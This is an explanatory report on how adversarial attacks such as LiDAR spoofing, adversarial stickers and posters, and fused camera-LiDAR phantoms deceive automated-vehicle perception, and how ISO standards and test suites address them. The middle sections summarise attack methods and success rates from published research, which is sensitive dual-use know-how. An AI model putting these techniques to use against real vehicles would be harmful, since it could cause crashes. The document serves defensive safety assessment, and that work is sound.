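# Attack resilience of camera and LiDAR perception in connected vehicles: what safety standards and test suites require

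## How a connected vehicle sees the road, and what safety assurance is

A connected and automated vehicle does some or all of its own driving and exchanges data by radio with other vehicles, roadside equipment or its manufacturer. It relies mostly on cameras and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, to find cars, pedestrians, lane markings and signs. Perception is the part of the driving system that turns sensor readings into a list of objects, positions and signs. The list can be wrong because a part has broken, because the system cannot handle the light or weather, or because someone is deliberately deceiving the system. Attack resilience is the ability to keep driving safely, or at least stop safely, while perception is under attack.

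How much a wrong list matters depends partly on who is responsible for noticing the error. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016, provides the common vocabulary and defines six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent text, and iTeh's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* reproduces a good part of it. The levels divide up the "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, speed control, watching for objects and events, reacting to them and planning maneuvers, but not choosing the destination.

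A Level 1 feature takes over either steering or speed. A Level 2 feature takes over both, and the human driver still has to supervise. From Level 3 upward the system does all the driving, though at Levels 3 and 4 only within its operational design domain (the roads, speeds and weather its makers designed it for). At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over on request, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. A Level 4 system needs no such person. If something fails, it brings the vehicle to a stable stop (a "minimal risk condition" in J3016) by itself.

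The levels apply to individual features, so one car can be at Level 2 on the highway and at Level 0 a minute later. They describe the role the designers intended for a feature, regardless of how well it performs, so a higher level does not prove better perception. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it intervenes only for a moment.

### One obstacle, from light to brakes

Suppose an automated vehicle is approaching a broken-down car in its highway lane at 100 km/h. In *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) divide perception into four stages: sensors take measurements, software cleans and aligns them, algorithms detect and track objects such as the stopped car, and the system passes a structured list of those objects to planning.

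Each camera captures a flat image many times a second. A neural network, a program that has learned from labeled example images, searches each image for objects. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on perception (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), describes the output as a set of detections, each with a box in the image, a class such as "car" and a confidence score. Software then discards detections that score below a threshold. When a vehicle "misses" the stopped car, the network may well have produced a box for it, but with a score below the threshold.

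Cameras are cheap, and they capture the color of a traffic light and the number on a speed sign. A single image does not record depth, so a small car nearby and a large one far away can fill the same pixels. Software has to infer the distance, and it is least accurate for objects that are far away, partly hidden or low in texture. Darkness and glare also deprive cameras of usable light.

LiDAR measures distance directly. It sends out a laser pulse, times the echo, and calculates the distance as the speed of light multiplied by the delay, divided by two. An echo from a car 60 meters away returns after 0.4 microseconds. Many such measurements form a set of 3D points called a point cloud. A second neural network detects car-shaped clusters in the point cloud and outputs 3D boxes. LiDAR works well at night because it emits its own light.

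LiDAR is weaker at long range because fewer of its beams hit each object. If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart, neighboring beams land about 17 centimeters apart at 50 meters, so each row puts roughly ten points on the back of a car 1.8 meters wide. At 100 meters, each row puts five points on the car and half as many rows hit it, so the network has a quarter of the points to work with. *SARFusion* (2026), a paper on combining cameras and LiDAR, lists bad weather, incomplete echoes and sensor malfunction as further problems. A point cloud also carries little information about appearance.

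Manufacturers disagree about how much of this hardware a vehicle needs. In Gupta and Passerone's comparison, Tesla's system has 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no LiDAR, while the sixth-generation Waymo robotaxi has 13 cameras, 4 LiDAR units and 6 radars. Radar, which uses radio waves, measures speed well and works in fog, but its resolution is coarser. Of the two companies, only Waymo can argue that LiDAR will detect what the cameras miss.

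Where a vehicle has both sensors, sensor fusion combines their data into one description of the scene. Early fusion joins the raw data. Software works out which pixel each LiDAR point falls on using a calibration matrix, which encodes the sensors' positions and orientations relative to each other. In PointPainting, one of the methods that *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) reviews, a network first scores each pixel for classes such as car and road, and software then attaches the scores to the LiDAR points. A single detector can then learn from both sensors' data. If a knock shifts the camera slightly, however, the scores are attached to the wrong points. *MLF-4DRCNet* (2025) describes such methods as highly sensitive to calibration.

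In late fusion, each sensor's software produces its own list of detected objects, and the system then merges the lists. Typically, it projects the LiDAR's 3D box into the camera image and calculates the intersection over union with the camera's box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the result is above a set threshold, the system treats the two boxes as the same object. According to *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), late fusion tolerates partial sensor failure. However, it discards detail from each sensor that could have helped interpret the other's data. Many current designs fall between early and late fusion and merge the networks' intermediate results, often on a shared bird's-eye view of the surroundings.

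The choice of fusion stage affects security. Early and mid-level designs combine the sensor data before any separate check, so, as Gupta and Passerone point out, a disturbance in one stream can spread into the shared result. Late fusion keeps separate detections that software can compare, but deciding what to do when they disagree is harder. Suppose the LiDAR detects the stopped car but the camera does not. If the vehicle brakes only when both sensors agree, it hits the car. If it brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it also brakes for every false alarm, and an attacker who can fool one sensor can stop it at will. Khan and colleagues therefore treat the rule that reconciles the sensors as a separate target.

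Tracking software then links detections over time to estimate each object's speed and filter out flickers. Planning software predicts where each object is heading and picks a path, and control software turns that path into commands for the throttle, steering and brakes. Each module uses the previous one's output as if it were correct, so an error in perception carries through to those commands.

With half a second of delay and firm braking at 6 meters per second squared, a vehicle traveling at 100 km/h needs about 78 meters to stop. It can stop in time if the stopped car enters the list at 100 meters, but if the car enters at 50 meters, the vehicle is still doing about 66 km/h when it hits. An assessor therefore needs to know how far away perception detects the car and how steadily it tracks it.

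### Where outside data comes in

A connected vehicle also receives V2X ("vehicle-to-everything") messages by radio from other vehicles, infrastructure or networks, such as a warning about a breakdown ahead. Gupta and Passerone count these messages among the inputs that need protection, along with images and point clouds. In cooperative perception, vehicles or roadside units share sensor data or detections, so the approaching vehicle can have the stopped car on its list before its own sensors have a line of sight to it. The benefit depends on the shared data being accurate and not deliberately falsified.

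Many automated vehicles also use a detailed stored map, matching sensor readings against it to work out their own position. If the map or the match is off by a lane's width, the planner can place a car stopped in the lane on the shoulder, even when perception has detected the car correctly.

Software updates change how a vehicle perceives the road, so test results for one version may not hold for the next. When Tesla began to drop radar in favor of cameras alone in mid-2021, it sent existing cars a new function for detecting degraded camera views, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Fleet data mostly flows from customers' vehicles to the manufacturer, which can use it to count failures and train new networks. If a network is trained on bad fleet data, an update can then spread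 the resulting errors to every vehicle.

### Safety assurance, and four things people confuse

Safety assurance is the work of giving people good reason to believe that a system is acceptably safe. It includes analysis, testing, documentation and monitoring after sale. The result is often a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes this as a structured argument from evidence that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. Standards, approval rules, benchmarks and test suites can all contribute to that argument, and people discussing vehicle safety often confuse them.

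An engineering standard is an agreed document about how to do something, such as how to rate hazards or name the levels of automation. Under the World Trade Organization definitions in ANSI's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022), compliance with a standard is voluntary, while compliance with a technical regulation is mandatory. The ISO version of J3016 states that its use is "entirely voluntary". Standards gain force when someone with power refers to them, such as a carmaker writing one into a supplier's contract or a regulator borrowing from one. For example, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a formal demand for information from Tesla, uses J3016's definition of the driving task.

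An approval rule sets the conditions under which a manufacturer may put a vehicle on the market. In Europe and Japan, the usual route is type approval, in which an authority decides whether a vehicle model meets the rules. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, checks afterward. Tesla certified its Cybercab this way. The vehicle has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals and entered commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry that day into the process and data behind the certification, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

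A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The rules mostly require a broader kind of assurance. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible, demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk and monitor it in service, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In a March 2026 session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The forum considered two legal texts, which may explain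 the difference.

A dataset benchmark is a fixed collection of recorded sensor data that people have labeled with the correct answers, plus a formula for scoring a detector against those labels. KITTI is the best-known example in driving. Benchmarks make it easy to compare detectors, and anyone can repeat the comparison. But a recording does not change when the software brakes, so a benchmark cannot measure collisions. If a detector finds 90% of cars, that score also does not show whether the missed 10% include cars the vehicle could hit.

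A test suite is a set of procedures to run on a system under stated conditions, usually with a criterion for passing. For example, a car might have to drive toward a stationary dummy car at 50 km/h and stop without touching it. Engineers can run these tests on a track or in a simulator. In a closed-loop test, perception errors affect how the car drives and can cause collisions, which a benchmark cannot show. A test suite may reuse benchmark recordings, and an approval rule may require a test suite or refer to a standard. However, a good benchmark score does not authorize anyone to sell a car, and a vehicle can be approved without having undergone a given test.

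### Three ways to miss a stopped car

Back on the highway, the automated vehicle fails to brake and hits the stopped car. Any of the following could be the reason:

(a) a sensor has failed;

(b) low sun has blinded the camera;

(c) someone has placed a deceptive object that makes perception overlook the car.

The damage is the same each time. The evidence that could have shown in advance that the vehicle was safe is not.

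Case (a) is a fault, an abnormal condition such as a broken part or a software error that can make a system fail. The text that iTeh reproduces gives the example of a Level 3 system that loses a radar and can no longer reliably detect objects ahead. The system prompts the user to take over and keeps driving for several seconds while reducing speed. To show that a design does this, a manufacturer needs to know how often the part fails, what share of failures the system detects, and how fast it reacts. Engineers can test much of this directly by disconnecting the sensor and observing the response.

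Disconnecting a camera does not test for case (b), a performance insufficiency, because in that case every part works as built. NHTSA is investigating nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's camera-only driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving, in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. The alleged defect is that the system fails to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver in time. Tesla's analysis found that an updated warning function might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of those the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

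NHTSA's next requests give a fair idea of the evidence that case (b) requires. In its July 2026 letter, the agency asks for the maximum distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long after the view is first obscured the system recognizes the problem, and how long after that first obstruction it alerts the driver. To estimate risk from these figures, an assessor would also need to estimate how often drivers meet those conditions. Even past crashes are hard to count, because NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's internal data and labeling could have led to under-reporting.

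Case (c) involves an adversarial input, which is a scene, object or signal that someone has designed to cause perception errors. Gupta and Passerone collect demonstrations of such attacks, including a printed pattern on a car's hood that hid the car from a detector. A self-check may not find anything wrong, because the sensors can be healthy and the light good. These inputs also have no natural frequency to look up, because someone chooses to introduce them, presumably after finding that they work. Useful evidence covers who could mount the attack, with what access and knowledge, and what happens when a competent tester, preferably one who knows about the defenses, tries it.

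A second sensor can add less protection against an attacker than against random faults. Suppose the camera software and the LiDAR software each miss a stopped car once in 1,000 approaches. If the misses are independent, both happen together once in a million approaches. Hardware faults in separate parts can be close to independent. Fog degrades both sensors at once, so the one-in-a-million figure is too optimistic for bad weather. An attacker can look for a single object that defeats both sensors, so the figure is not evidence of safety against attack.

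## Attacks on cameras, LiDAR and their fusion

An attack on perception is a deliberate attempt to make the vehicle's list of objects, positions and signs wrong or late. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks since about 2015, mostly in laboratories and on recorded data. How much an assessor should worry about them depends largely on whether two claims are true, namely that fusion defeats attacks because fooling a camera and a LiDAR at the same time is too hard, and that attacks that work in the laboratory also work on the road.

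### What an attacker wants, touches and knows

Attackers have four main goals. They can hide an object, such as a stopped car, so that the vehicle drives into it. They can make the system detect an object that isn't there, so that the vehicle brakes hard or stays where it is. They can make the system mistake one thing for another, such as a 30 km/h sign for an 80 km/h sign. They can also delay the system's output by overloading the software. At 100 km/h, the vehicle travels 2.8 meters for every tenth of a second of delay.

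Hiding a real object from a vehicle's perception system is usually harder than making it detect a phantom one. To hide a stopped car, an attack has to work almost continuously until it is too late to brake, while a phantom that lasts a few frames may be enough to trigger hard braking.

Attacks also differ in where they enter the system. An attacker can change the scene itself, for example by putting a sticker on a sign, or interfere with the sensor's signal by sending it light, laser pulses or radio-frequency energy. An attacker can also send false data over a radio link, which a later section covers, or corrupt the model, usually through its training data. Khan and colleagues survey some studies in which bad training data makes an ordinary traffic cone trigger lane-detection errors.

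The third question is what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, a black-box attacker sees only its outputs, and a gray-box attacker is somewhere in between. Black-box attackers often design their attack on a public model and hope it transfers to the target. LiDAR spoofing means feeding the sensor false signals that it accepts as real. In that setting, the same labels usually refer to knowledge of when and where the sensor fires. Knowledge and access both affect the attack-feasibility ratings of a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which the next section explains.

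### How each kind of attack causes an error

A camera network's confidence score combines evidence from many small features, such as edges and textures. In training, the network learns to weight the features that separate cars from background in its example images, which may not be the features a person would look for. A printed pattern can contain features that count heavily against "car" and lower a real car's score below the threshold, while another pattern can raise the score of an empty patch of road above it. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes posters that look like ordinary road surface to a driver but make camera-based detectors report an object. Gupta and Passerone report that these posters worked against several detectors and in a physical test.

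Projected light works because a camera pixel records light from any source. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier read it as 80. In another, lights flickered too fast for people to notice, but the flicker left stripes across the sign in the image because many cameras read an image row by row. A third team made patches that look harmless by day but reflect the vehicle's own headlights back at the camera. Infrared light is also invisible to drivers, but Khan and colleagues point out that automotive cameras have filters that block much of it. The attacker therefore needs far more power, and too much light can saturate the camera and make the false object less convincing.

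A LiDAR converts arrival times into distances. If a false pulse arrives 0.1 microseconds after the sensor fires, the LiDAR records a point 15 meters away, even if nothing is there. Enough such points in the right arrangement look like a car. *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2021) describes how an attacker can hide a real car by moving its points outside the box that the car occupies, so that the detector doesn't recognize it. A cruder method overwhelms the receiver with pulses, so that the car appears as scattered noise.

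An object with a carefully chosen shape can mislead LiDAR detectors through real echoes, without any false signal. Its surface determines where the few hundred points land, and their arrangement can resemble the wrong class or no class at all. Researchers cited by Gupta and Passerone 3D-printed polyhedrons that detectors misclassified as vehicles.

*PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports that deliberate electromagnetic interference can disturb a LiDAR's receiving circuit, monitoring sensors and beam-steering parts, even after strict testing for electromagnetic compatibility. Passing such a test is therefore not good evidence that a LiDAR can resist an attack.

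### What researchers have tested so far

Khan and colleagues started with 124 candidate papers and kept 48 peer-reviewed studies from 2019 to 2025, which they sorted into 20 attack methods. In 41 studies, the attack manipulates the sensor's input. Only seven studies investigate attacks on fusion, and some of those corrupt just one sensor's data. Four examine coordinated attacks on several sensors.

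The survey also counts 15 studies with real-world tests. The true number may be higher, since the survey's summary table lists light or weather conditions for more than 15 studies. Either way, many results come only from recordings or simulation. Black-box attacks are mostly on cameras, while studies of LiDAR and radar attacks tend to assume a well-informed attacker. None of the 48 studies examines an attack that degrades perception slowly over months.

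Sixteen studies propose a defense that involves several sensors. According to the survey, such proposals often lack evidence that the fusion software would stop the attack, so some of the confidence in fusion is untested. But the literature also overrepresents successful attacks, because failed ones are harder to publish.

### LiDAR spoofing reaches road speeds

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, lists early physical tests of LiDAR spoofing, which took place at very short range. Petit and colleagues attacked from 1 meter away in 2015, and Sun and colleagues (2020) and Hallyburton and colleagues (2022) from 5 meters. In *You Can't See Me* (2022), Cao and colleagues removed a traffic cone from the point cloud at distances of 2 to 4 meters. They also attacked a moving target, but at no more than 5 km/h.

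Some of these results sound stronger than they are. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, describes a 2023 experiment in which attacker and victim were both driving, but side by side, so their relative speed was zero. *WIP* (2023), a progress report on removal attacks, notes that the earlier work it builds on tested only one LiDAR model.

Sato and colleagues presented a much more realistic test at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2025. A human drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR along a flat, straight private road at up to 60 km/h. A pedestrian stood 2 meters from the lane, and the team tried to hide them using a roadside device 10 meters from the pedestrian. The attack began when the car was up to 110 meters from the device. The team made four runs at each speed and measured how often a detector missed the pedestrian.

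The table shows the results at 60 km/h for two LiDARs. The AT128 marks its pulses to protect against interference, and the team used a different attack and detector for it. The columns without an attack show the team's detection rates converted into misses.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack | Hesai AT128, no attack | Hesai AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
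| 60–70 m | 24% missed | 100% | 0% missed | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The result for the Horizon is convincing. A vehicle at 60 km/h needs about 31 meters to stop, assuming the same delay and braking as in the highway example. Without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time at distances between 10 and 40 meters. The attack hid the pedestrian completely at distances down to 30 meters and almost completely down to 20 meters.

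The AT128 figures are harder to interpret. Beyond 40 meters, the attack clearly worked. Between 20 and 30 meters, the detector missed the pedestrian as often without an attack as with one, so the 50% "success rate" there reflects a weak detector rather than the attack. Between 30 and 40 meters, the detector still found the pedestrian in 13% of cases. At ten scans a second, the LiDAR would complete about six scans over that stretch. If the scans are independent, the chance of at least one detection is better than even, but whether one is enough to start braking depends on the tracking software.

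Sato and colleagues also tested adding a phantom wall to the readings of an older LiDAR with a predictable scan pattern. At 60 km/h, they injected an average of about 1,000 false points when the wall was 20 to 30 meters ahead. In 2021, *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* had assumed that a state-of-the-art attacker could inject at most 200 points, so the number attackers can inject has grown quickly.

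A person was driving in those runs, so the team tested how a self-driving vehicle would respond, using a small research vehicle that ran Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped 7 meters short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but hit it under attack. In a separate run, it stopped in front of a phantom wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. In these closed-loop tests, false points caused a collision and a needless stop. But the vehicle was moving at 5 km/h in the collision test and 15 km/h in the phantom-wall test, and it detected obstacles by grouping nearby LiDAR points, with no camera to check them against.

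Spoofing can also corrupt a vehicle's LiDAR-based position estimate. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack of this kind on a robot traveling a long distance.

### LiDARs that vary or mark their pulses

Many newer LiDARs make spoofing harder, some by varying the timing of their pulses. An attacker cannot predict where such a sensor is pointing, and so cannot place false points precisely. Sato and colleagues consider this an effective defense against the phantom wall in their experiment. It is less effective against attacks that hide real objects, because swamping the real echoes does not require precise timing. *Navigating Threats* describes a removal attack from 2024 that works without synchronization.

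Other LiDARs mark their pulses by sending them in pairs with a particular gap and accepting only echoes with the same gap. This is a weak form of authentication, because an attacker who sends enough pulses will match the gap by chance. On two of the marked LiDARs that Sato and colleagues tested, the 2024 attack removed at most about 20% of the points in the target area. On a third model, it removed all the points in that area because the marks were so simple.

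The team then designed a stronger attack that uses partial knowledge of the sensor's scan timing. In the laboratory, it removed 96% to 100% of the points on the two better-protected LiDARs. Outdoors, it hid a parked car 12 meters from one of them 98% of the time over 15 seconds. The weaker results at close range on the moving car came mainly from the attacker's equipment, which sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's signal. The team expects this equipment to improve, so the gap in the table gives little assurance that pulse marking will keep working.

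Manufacturers could use more complex marks, but these need more laser power, which can endanger people's eyes. Keeping the total power the same can shorten the sensor's range. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other, not necessarily to withstand an attacker.

Detecting the attack may be a simpler defense. Flooding a LiDAR produces a distinctive random pattern of points, which Sato and colleagues think software could detect fairly easily. The car could then slow down. An attacker could still stop traffic this way, but a needless stop is usually better than hitting a pedestrian. The same group pursues detection in a later journal article, *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025).

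### Does fusion defeat attacks?

Fusing camera and LiDAR data should make attacks harder. A sticker that fools a camera does not change a car's shape, which LiDAR measures, and false laser pulses do not put a car in the camera image. An attacker who has to fool both sensors needs more skill, more equipment or a more cleverly designed object.

Some of the best results in favor of fusion come from an attack on it in *Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used software to design pedestrian-like 3D objects that detectors would miss, then digitally inserted them 5 to 15 meters ahead of the vehicle in 50 recorded moments from the nuScenes driving dataset. They tested a camera-only detector and one that combined camera and LiDAR. The camera-only detector missed objects optimized against it alone 78% of the time. The fusion detector missed those same objects 23% of the time, barely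 more than the 20% for an ordinary generated pedestrian.

But that protection disappeared when the team designed objects to fool both the camera detector and the fusion detector. These objects fooled the camera detector in 68% of trials, the fusion detector in 96% and both in 64%. Without any new optimization, they fooled other pairs of detectors in 54% to 66% of trials.

These figures are limited evidence about real cars because the team did not build any of the objects and simulated the LiDAR echoes. Li and colleagues call the attack black-box, but their design software could query the detectors 800 times for each object and read their confidence scores, which a roadside attacker cannot do with someone else's car. Their comparison with earlier work also contains errors. For two older attacks, the reported rate of fooling both detectors is higher than the rate of fooling the camera detector,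 which is impossible.

Attackers can also exploit what each sensor cannot measure. A box around an object in a camera image gives the object's direction but not its distance, so the object could be anywhere in a widening region of space called a frustum. In the frustum attack by Hallyburton and colleagues (2022), the attacker injects false LiDAR points in the same direction as a real car but at a different distance. When the software projects these points into the image, they fall inside the real car's box. The data from both sensors then indicate a car in that direction, and the camera cannot reliably show which distance is right. According to Gupta and Passerone, Hallyburton and colleagues tested the attack on three LiDAR-only designs and on five models that combined camera and LiDAR data at different stages.

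An attacker could also fake the same object in both sensors. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) simulated this by adding cars and pedestrians to 400 scenes from the KITTI dataset, using matching image patches and LiDAR points. The detector accepted 342 of the phantoms, or 85.5%. Khan and Hasan present the result as quantitative evidence that an attacker can defeat fusion by making the sensors agree.

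The experiment does not establish that much. Its detector, PointPillars, is designed to use only LiDAR. Khan and Hasan describe a step that attaches image data to the points before detection, but they report no run with only the false points or only the false image, so the image may have contributed little or nothing. They also built the phantoms from recordings of real objects. A detector that accepts a perfect copy of a car's data is working as designed, and the hard part for an attacker is producing that copy on a moving vehicle. Khan and Hasan acknowledge that they simulated the outcome of an attack and leave the physical test for later.

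Cao and colleagues (2021) 3D-printed an object that affects both cameras and LiDAR, and Zhu and colleagues (2024) made objects that disturb cameras, LiDAR and radar at once. Such objects are more worrying than two synchronized devices, because a single object is automatically in the same place for every sensor.

An attack on one sensor can cause a collision if the fusion software relies most on that sensor. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey that traces attacks from the sensor to the crash, reports that a LiDAR removal attack leads to a collision if LiDAR dominates the fusion and the spoofing is continuous enough. Extra LiDARs may not help much, since Sato and colleagues say manufacturers avoid overlapping their fields of view because of interference. Benchmarks such as *ATLAS* (2026) now test fusion detectors against simulated LiDAR attacks on recorded data,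 as a later section describes.

A manufacturer that can show what its software does when the sensors disagree can reasonably argue that fusion makes an attack on one sensor harder, but not that fusion defeats attacks altogether. It needs separate evidence for attacks that cause both sensors to give the same false result.

### Signs, and cars that remember them

Traffic signs are the best test of whether laboratory results carry over to real cars, because researchers have tried the same attacks on research models and on commercial cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving conditions. This showed that the attack can work on a real car, but only one system was tested.

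In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at NDSS 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They recreated three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from recognition systems, designed each against two public AI models, and tried them on stop signs and 25 mph signs. Not every car reads both signs, so they tested 30 combinations of attack, AI model, car and sign, three times each.

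Two of the 30 combinations worked, both on the same car's stop-sign reader and both in three out of three attempts. The other 28 never worked. The average success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with 51.6% for transfer to unfamiliar models in the original papers. The attack with the highest original rate, 89.8%, did not fool any car, while one that succeeded had an original rate of only 18.9%. The laboratory figures were too high on average and poor predictors of which attack would succeed.

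One possible reason is that three of the four models kept a sign in memory until the car had passed it. When the researchers showed these cars a sign for one second and then hid it for a minute, the cars still displayed it at the right place. An attack that makes such a car register a fake sign has to succeed only once, but an attack that hides a real sign has to succeed at every moment when the recognition system could recognize and store it.

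Wang and colleagues turn this into a formula. Suppose the approach to the sign contains *m* stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a detection, and an attack succeeds on each with probability *f*. Then

- the chance of hiding the sign is *f*<sup>*m*</sup>;
- the chance of inventing one is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

If an attack has a 50% chance of working on each of five stretches, it hides an object on all five 3% of the time and invents one on at least one stretch 97% of the time. A laboratory that averages over frames would report 50% for both.

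The researchers also applied the formula to measurements on research models, using a separate probability for each distance range. One attack hid a stop sign in 89% of frames within 5 meters but in only 3% of frames between 15 and 20 meters. It averaged 47.5%, but its estimated success against a car with memory was 5.2%. For black-box attacks, average hiding success fell from 39% to 13%, while the success of an attack that invents a sign rose to 64%. The formula treats each distance range as independent, but an attack that works at one distance probably has a better chance at the next, so memory may reduce hiding success by less than these estimates suggest.

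Memory also cannot explain all the results on the commercial cars. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign reader, and both successful attacks were against a car that has it. Perhaps the public models were too different from the ones in the cars.

The low success rate does not prove that the cars are safe. An attack that works half the time will still fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. The tests took place at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 meters, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If a car can store a sign within one second, the slow test gave it several times as many chances as it would have on a road. Hiding attacks might therefore do better in normal traffic. The team did not try to make the commercial cars detect signs that weren't there, although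 its formula suggests that this is the easier attack.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results generalize to at least 33% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. They based that figure on the total sales of five brands, but tested only four of those brands, with one model from each. Cars from the same brand can use different cameras and software, so the estimate is generous.

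### From the laboratory to a production vehicle

Attacks that succeed in the laboratory vary in how well they work under real-world conditions. Sign attacks lost most of their effect on commercial cars, while LiDAR removal on the Horizon did not get noticeably weaker as the car's speed rose from 10 to 60 km/h. For shaped objects, *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) reports that attacks transferred from simulation to the real world, and concludes that simulation can be an effective proxy. Part of the difference may be that false pulses act on the sensor before any software runs, and an attacker can buy the same sensor to practice on, while a sticker has to fool a particular network that the carmaker keeps secret.

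Even so, the LiDAR results do not come from a production vehicle. Sato and colleagues measured missed pedestrians at 60 km/h and collisions at 5 km/h, but had no test site where a car could drive itself at high speed under attack. They think a crash at such speeds is very likely feasible. They also acknowledge that companies such as Waymo may have countermeasures unknown to outsiders, and they informed companies working on Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles before publication. A robotaxi that also has cameras and radars can use those sensors to detect a pedestrian, unless its software gives them too little weight.

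The attack also needs costly equipment and a straight, flat road, and the attacker must know the LiDAR's height. Someone at the roadside who wants to hurt people could throw a rock instead. Sato and colleagues reply that spoofing targets the technology itself, so it might appeal to someone who wants to ruin a robotaxi company's reputation. That motive seems plausible, but the experiments provide no evidence on how often anyone would try.

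Research on fusion still lacks a physical attack on the cameras and LiDAR of a production vehicle while it drives itself. The two 2026 studies of fusion were digital, and the road test at 60 km/h used LiDAR alone. In their study of signs, Wang and colleagues judged success by what the car displayed to the driver and did not test whether a car would run a stop sign or speed up as a result.

Outsiders could run some of these tests, but they would have trouble interpreting a failed attack. If a production car brakes for a pedestrian whom the attacker has tried to hide, the reason could be the camera, the LiDAR's pulse marking, the tracking software or a badly aimed laser. An assessor would need the manufacturer's logs to identify the cause and judge whether the same defense would hold against a better attacker.

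## Fault, performance limit or attack: how the engineering standards divide the causes

Three engineering standards divide up the reasons why a vehicle might fail to detect a stopped car. ISO 26262 covers faults, ISO 21448 covers performance insufficiencies and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks. Manufacturers apply all three to the same vehicle, often with separate teams. The division works well for a dead sensor or low sun, but it is much less clear for an object that someone has placed at the roadside to deceive the sensors, because the object can affect perception exactly as an unlucky reflection does.

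### Faults: ISO 26262

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Its third part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), excludes "the nominal performance" of those systems from its scope. If a camera perception system misses 5% of stopped cars because its designers could not make it more accurate, those misses are not faults under the standard, even if they cause crashes.

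*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which classifies faults in outward-facing sensors, gives examples of what the standard does cover. A LiDAR photodetector that loses sensitivity is a random hardware failure. A firmware crash is a systematic failure, meaning it comes from a mistake in development and can recur in every vehicle with the same software.

The central method is the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers first define the item, meaning the function under analysis and its boundaries. They then look for ways in which the function could go wrong. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, use three simple prompts for this step: omission, commission and incorrect function. Applied to braking, the vehicle might not brake for a stopped car, might brake for nothing, or might brake too weakly.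 The engineers combine each malfunction with a driving situation and rate the combination on three scales:

- Severity is how bad the injuries would be, from S0 (none) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal).
- Exposure is how often vehicles are in that situation, from E0 (practically never) to E4 (more than 10% of operating time).
- Controllability is how likely the driver or other people are to avoid the harm, from C0 (easily) to C3 (fewer than 90% of people would manage).

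Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. If the risk is too low for an ASIL, ordinary quality management is enough. The standard has a lookup table, but adding the three digits gives the same result if none is zero. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A.

For the stopped car on the highway, a crash at 100 km/h without braking has severity S3, and highway driving has exposure E4. A Level 4 vehicle has no driver to step in, so controllability is C3. The three class numbers add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. In a Level 2 car, an analyst might argue that most supervising drivers would brake in time, which would lower controllability to C2 and the rating to ASIL C.

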